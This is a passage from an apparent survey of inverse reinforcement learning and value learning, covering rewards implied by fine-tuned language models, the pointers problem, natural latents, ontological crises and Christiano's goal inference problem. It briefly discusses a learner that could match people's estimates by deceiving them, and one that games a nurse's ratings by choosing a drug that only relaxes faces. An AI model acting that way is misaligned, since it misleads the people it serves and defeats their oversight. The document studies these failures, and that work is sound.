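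| Model | Reward with the halfway copy subtracted | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6–62.7% | 46.0–49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2–59.8% | 44.9–46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3–61.0% | 40.3–44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9–66.8% | 48.1–50.6% |

The method also beat SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn only from demonstrations, on all three sets of instructions. On a fourth benchmark, where conversations are scored from 1 to 10, it scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the fine-tuned models.

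### Does this reward add anything to the policy?

The log-probability is computed from the policy, so on its own it adds no information. The theorem of Cao and colleagues gives such a reward for any policy that assigns every action some probability, including a model fine-tuned on nonsense. The implied reward Q(s,a) − V(s′) is no better determined, because adding the same number to all the raw scores after a given text changes V but none of the probabilities, so fine-tuning cannot determine which number is right. When Li and colleagues used V to undo the shaping, win rates fell by about 2 to 9 points.

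The data determine the difference in total reward between two complete answers to the same prompt, because the shaping cancels. This difference equals the difference in the answers' log-probabilities, so a more probable answer gets a higher reward even if it is worse. Suppose 99% of experts answer a question correctly, spread evenly over a thousand phrasings, and 1% give the same wrong answer in the same words. The wrong answer is then about ten times as probable as any correct one, so it gets the highest reward. A reader would rank the answers by whether they are correct, a feature that the probability of the exact words represents poorly.

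The reward that worked well compares two policies, so it does contain something extra, namely the direction in which fine-tuning was moving the model. If training also penalises the model for straying from π_final, with weight λ, the best policy is proportional to

π_final × (π_final / π_half)^(1/λ).

For example, if the second half of fine-tuning doubled an answer's probability from 1% to 2%, the new training at λ = 1 doubles it again, before rescaling. The higher win rates show that going further in the same direction helps, but not that the model has learned what the experts were trying to achieve.

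Li and colleagues offer two further arguments. The first is a theorem that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The theorem assumes a penalty that keeps the reward well determined, but the equivalence with IQ-Learn assumes no extra penalty, so it is unclear whether the theorem covers the reward they use. The second is an example in which they changed a number in a correct solution to a maths problem, and the reward was low at the wrong digit. This is the right kind of test because the expert would not give that answer. But a single case is little evidence, and the model's own low probability for the digit might have revealed the same error.

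Zeng and colleagues describe an alternative in which a separate network learns the reward. It learns to score the experts' answers above the model's own, and the model then trains on those scores. Supervised fine-tuning and SPIN are special cases of this. A separate network could generalise differently from the policy, so its rankings might be useful where the policy's probabilities are not. We can test whether the network has learned the experts' goal in the same ways as before, such as by comparing its rankings with the experts' on answers that neither they nor the model would write.

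### When copying is enough

Ho and Ermon ask why one should learn a reward if the aim is to imitate the expert. Learning a reward can take a lot of computation, and the reward still does not tell the learner how to act. They add that researchers often judge IRL methods by how well the resulting policies perform, and that a direct method can achieve this performance without a reward. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between GAIL and AIRL when nothing changed between training and testing.

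The argument for copying is stronger when a feature is missing. In the original room, a robot that copies the expert's frequencies earns −6.0 per trip, while one that infers a reward from length alone earns −10.0. Copying doesn't rely on an explanation of the expert's choices, so a wrong explanation can't mislead the robot. Both methods fail if the expert responds to something the robot cannot observe, such as how full the cup is.

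Cloning also requires no practice, which matters when mistakes are dangerous. GAIL needed about as much practice as it took to train the experts from the true reward, and Ho and Ermon suggest starting it from a clone to save time. Cloning may be enough for short tasks with plenty of demonstrations.

It is hard to know that nothing will change. If someone removes the laptop, a robot that copies the expert keeps taking the 6-metre route, although the expert would switch to the 4-metre one on most trips. Each detour adds only two metres. If someone instead moves the laptop to route B, the robot carries its cup past the laptop on nearly every trip, and the policy cannot detect the problem because its training never represented laptops.

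## When the expert's concepts are not the learner's

An engineer can give a robot a laptop detector if it cannot recognise laptops, but some things that experts care about have no detector. A nurse who turns a patient in bed wants the patient to be comfortable, but she can only estimate comfort from the patient's face, posture and pulse. Comfort is a hidden (or latent) variable because she infers it without observing it directly. In the earlier cup example, the expert could see whether the cup was full.

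Let Z stand for the hidden variables, o for what the nurse has observed, and u for how much she values each state of affairs. A perfectly consistent nurse picks the action a with the highest

E[u(Z) | o, a].

This average uses her own beliefs about Z, so her behaviour depends on both her beliefs and her values. A learner that misjudges her beliefs will usually misjudge her values too.

### False beliefs that look like preferences

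Suppose route C is closed again, so the expert chooses between the 4-metre route A and the 6-metre route B. Someone has taken the laptop away, but the expert still believes, with probability p, that it is beside route A. The expert loses one point per metre, and w is the weight on each second near the laptop. With β = 1,

ln(P(B)/P(A)) = −6 − (−4 + 2pw) = −2 − 2pw.

If the expert is certain the laptop is there (p = 1) and w = −4, this comes to 6, which gives odds of about 403 to 1, the same as when the laptop really was there. A learner that knows the laptop is gone, and assumes the expert knows it too, therefore wrongly infers, as before, that the expert values extra route length at 3 points per metre.

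A learner that allows for false beliefs avoids this mistake but cannot separate p from w, because the expert's choices determine only their product, pw. For example, three experts could each take B about 7.4 times as often as A. One is certain the laptop is there and loses 2 points per second near it, another thinks there is a 50% chance and loses 4, and the third thinks there is a 10% chance and loses 20.

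Showing the expert the laptop would separate them. If the odds then rise from 7.4 to 403, w = −4, and the earlier choices imply that p was 0.5. But this works only if the learner knows what the expert saw and when.

In longer tasks, the expert also has beliefs about where each action leads. In the earlier world of five states and two actions, behaviour already left five of the ten reward numbers undetermined, and the beliefs add forty more unknowns. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually handle this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The learner can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. Methods that learn from recorded transitions without building a model of the environment make the same assumption implicitly.

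If the reward is known, researchers can instead infer the expert's beliefs from the expert's behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who get 1 point for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the direction of each serve shows how the server thinks it will affect the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. They could do so because there is little doubt about what a server wants, whereas in IRL the reward is unknown.

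Cognitive scientists have built models that infer a person's beliefs and desires together. In the Bayesian theory of mind, an observer assumes that a person plans sensibly from beliefs that may be false, and looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain the person's actions. A related approach assumes that attention has a cost, and infers that cost along with the reward. Rawat and Rust nevertheless find relatively little work on whether people's poor choices come from irrational beliefs or from an inability to find the best option.

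Such a model needs a list of the things the person might have beliefs about. The learner in the laptop example did not know what the expert believed, but it had the concept of a laptop.

### Values that depend on hidden variables

The learner may not have the expert's concept at all. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is a basic obstacle to learning what people value, even if people are perfectly rational. His argument has five premises:

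1. Most of the things in a person's picture of the world are hidden variables. Eyes register light, and the person infers trees, cars and other people from it.
2. People's values depend on these inferred things. A smile matters because of the happiness behind it, and not every smile has happiness behind it.
3. People value the things themselves and not their own estimates of them. You may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, although you will never find out.
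4. People can act only on their estimates, and they estimate only what they need for the decision at hand.
5. A learner with a different model of the world may have nothing that corresponds to a given variable in the person's model. The world may contain nothing that corresponds to it either.

The learner must then either reason with the person's model and inherit its errors, or reason with its own, better model, in which the inputs to the person's reward may be undefined. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because the person's concepts seem to point at things in the world, and the learner has to work out what those things are, if they exist.

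The third and fourth premises cause trouble even when the learner has the right concept. Suppose a learner asks the nurse to rate photographs of patients by how likely each patient is to be comfortable. She gives a relaxed face 0.9 and a grimace 0.2. One drug makes 80% of patients comfortable, so their faces relax, and the rest still grimace. A second drug relaxes every patient's facial muscles but relieves no pain. The photographs after the first drug get an average rating of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and those after the second get 0.90. A learner that maximises her ratings will choose the second drug.

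Wentworth considers asking people to rank the learner's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. The nurse would then hear what the second drug does and reject it. But she would have to foresee every important consequence, which requires an accurate model of the world, and the action would have to fit into that model. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, could hardly rank proposals for genetic engineering.

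Observing more of her behaviour does not remove the difficulty, because her choices depend on her estimates and so carry no information about the errors in those estimates. Her choices also do not reveal how much she values the happiness of people they will never affect, for the same reason that behaviour could not reveal a taste for sunny weather.

### What if the concept refers to nothing?

Wentworth's example for the fifth premise is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. One objection is that if there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy. Abram Demski (2021) agrees in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* that this version of the example is harmless. The example is also harmless if the person's beliefs determine what they would value in a world without ghosts, provided the learner can infer this.

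Demski therefore uses a different example, in which a person believes they should be honest, work hard and not murder relatives because this keeps ancestral ghosts happy. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep the duties and drop the explanation, drop every value that depended on it, or keep some and not others. A learner could perhaps predict which would happen, but the person might not trust their first reaction and might want to think carefully before anyone treated it as their real values.

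Depression is a more practical case. People often talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce each other. A learner that modeled it the second way would have no single variable for depression. It should neither settle for convincing people that they are cured nor return to the cruder model and treat them less effectively.

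Demski suggests that the learner should use whatever model people would judge to be best at tracking what they care about. People already rely on experts like this, for example when they trust a psychiatrist's assessment of someone's depression over their own. The learner has to be judged against the true state, described in people's own terms, rather than against their estimates of it, because it could match those estimates by deceiving them. This seems right, but it depends on people being able to tell whether a learner tracks something they cannot observe. A nurse can compare a specialist's judgements with what patients say later, but she has much less evidence if the patients cannot speak.

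A different objection, from a reviewer of Wentworth's post, is that people do not have a fixed picture of the world. They start with a rough outline and consider many detailed hypotheses that would fill it in. If each hypothesis comes with a rule ι that maps its states to states of the outline, and r is the reward on the outline, then r(ι(s)) gives the reward of a state s under every hypothesis. A person can therefore be wrong about the details and still have well-defined values. This works as long as the truth fits the outline, and it may not for the believer in ghosts.

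### When two models must share a concept

The most hopeful reply is that good predictive models tend to contain the same concepts. Wentworth himself notes that trees form a pattern anyone could discover, because you can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice this pattern.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is guaranteed. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ by a hidden variable that satisfies mediation, meaning that once we know the variable, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. A variable satisfies a second condition, redundancy, if we can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

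Their theorem is that one agent's variable is certain to be a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, if and only if it is a natural latent. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the first agent's variable is a natural latent. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share passes through the second agent's variable, by mediation. The first agent's variable is part of that shared information, by redundancy, so the second agent's variable determines it.
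2. Suppose instead that redundancy fails, for example because X₁ alone does not determine the first agent's variable. The second agent could simply use X₁ as its own hidden variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything X₁ has to do with X₂. The first agent's variable is then not a function of the second's.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. We can measure it from any one region of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about those of a distant one. Any model that explains why the regions are related must therefore include the temperature in some form.

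Comfort may not meet all the conditions. Suppose half of all patients are comfortable, and that the face and the pulse each indicate this correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. Comfort then meets the first condition exactly, but neither observation determines it. A learner with no concept of comfort could predict the pulse from the face alone, using the rule that they agree 82% of the time. Its predictions about faces and pulses would be exactly as good as the nurse's, but the only variable in its model that could stand in for comfort would be the relaxed face.

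The theorem also has an approximate version, which limits how uncertain we can remain about the first agent's variable once we know the second's. The limit is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, the uncertainty about comfort that remains once we know the face. The limit is therefore 0.94 bits, compared with 1 bit if we knew nothing.

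Repeated observations can fix this. If the nurse takes two batches of 25 independent readings while the patient's condition stays the same, the majority in either batch is wrong less than once in a million times. Comfort is then very nearly a natural latent, and any model that explains why the batches agree must contain it. But this assumes that the readings err independently. If a drug kept the patient's face relaxed throughout, the two batches would agree and both be wrong about comfort. The guarantee is therefore strongest for things that have many independent observable effects, and weakest for the cases in Wentworth's second premise, where different states look alike from outside.

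Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. Even when they do, people and machines still have to find out which words refer to which latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes this line of work for having too few worked examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics.

### What measured agreement shows

Wentworth and Lorell also conclude from empirical evidence that, to a large extent, concepts converge by default. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the relevant concepts. They add that neural networks appear to represent many concepts that people recognise, and they cite work by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

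This is plausible for everyday concepts, and it fits the Masked IRL experiments, where a language model marked every relevant part of the robot's state when the instruction was clear. A learner that already has the concept of a laptop needs much less help to learn that someone wants to protect one.

A network can score high on overall agreement with an expert and still lack the one variable that matters. Suppose an expert represents a ward with 100 variables that vary independently and by equal amounts, and a network reproduces all of them exactly except the patient's comfort, which it omits. The network accounts for 99% of the variation. But if the expert's reward depends only on comfort, the teaching risk is 1, as high as for a network that represents nothing.

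Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than agreement between networks and people, since networks trained on similar data could share the same gap. Agreement on ordinary examples may also not last once a learner starts to optimise, as the robot arm that learned to spin showed. A useful test would therefore focus on the concept the reward depends on and include cases where its usual signs are misleading, such as a patient in pain with a relaxed face.

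### Carrying a goal from one model to another

If the expert's concept has no exact counterpart, the learner could look for the closest one. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to do this for a single agent that replaces its model of the world. The agent's goal refers to states of the old model, so the goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

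Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes, would avoid the problem. De Blanc rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what we want, and the agent may find ways to manipulate them.

His method looks for a map φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The reward of a new state is then the average reward of the old states it maps to. To find φ, the method also uses a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new (de Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse). Let T₀ and T₁ be the matrices that describe what an action does in the old and new models. The method tries to make

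T₁ ≈ ψT₀φ  and  T₀ ≈ φT₁ψ

for every action. The first condition means that we can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the starting state into the old model, making the prediction there, and translating the answer back. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings for corresponding states. An algorithm starts with random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

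De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. The table shows the best map from ten random starts, de Blanc's goal, and a second goal added here for comparison. The second goal gives the old cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 points.

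| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Reward for "stand at the right end" | Reward for "further right is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Both translated goals look sensible, but the translation loses some information. De Blanc says that translating from the new model to the old one and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is true at the ends of the corridor, but an agent in the new model's third cell returns to that cell only 28% of the time and usually ends up in one of its neighbours.

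De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, it requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. Different random starts also led to different answers, which shows that the search can get stuck.

A deeper weakness is that the method matches predictions without considering values. Suppose the old model has the states "comfortable" and "in distress", and the new model adds "in distress but sedated". If a sedated patient gives the same sensor readings as a comfortable one and responds to actions in the same way, the best map treats the two states as equivalent. Sedation then earns the full reward for comfort, although nobody decided that it should. The method also returns a map even when the best match is poor, whereas Demski wants a learner that recognises when there is no good translation and fails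 gracefully.

Applying this to an expert is harder still. De Blanc's agent has its old model written down as matrices, but a learner that watches a nurse would first have to infer her model from her behaviour, and different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour.

### Why unlimited behaviour would not settle it

Some of these difficulties can remain even with unlimited data. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

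In Christiano's argument, a learner that only has to match the person's performance can look up each action in the table and copy it. To do better, it must depart from the table in some places, so it has to identify which entries are mistakes. He therefore calls the model of the person's errors "the main affair".

Predicting an expert's actions more accurately does not help a learner identify what she wants, because even a perfect model would reproduce her mistakes too. Suppose a nurse's records show that she turns patients less often near the end of a night shift. She may be tired, or she may want to let them sleep. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but a learner that accepts the first will wake patients to turn them, while one that accepts the second will let them sleep.

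Nor does Christiano expect a simple theory of human error to fill the gap, because human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped. He thinks that describing how people depart from rational behaviour is unlikely to be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. The most likely principled answer to the question of what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn from a nurse. (Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity supports the same conclusion more formally.)

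Asking the person questions would add nothing to the table, which already includes their answer to every question anyone could ask them, under any conditions. Those answers can conflict, and the table does not show which to trust.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that when a preference is unclear, the learner could protect the person's ability to choose for themselves. This may well be a sensible default, but it requires the learner to recognise when someone is able to choose, which is another hidden variable.

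Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences.
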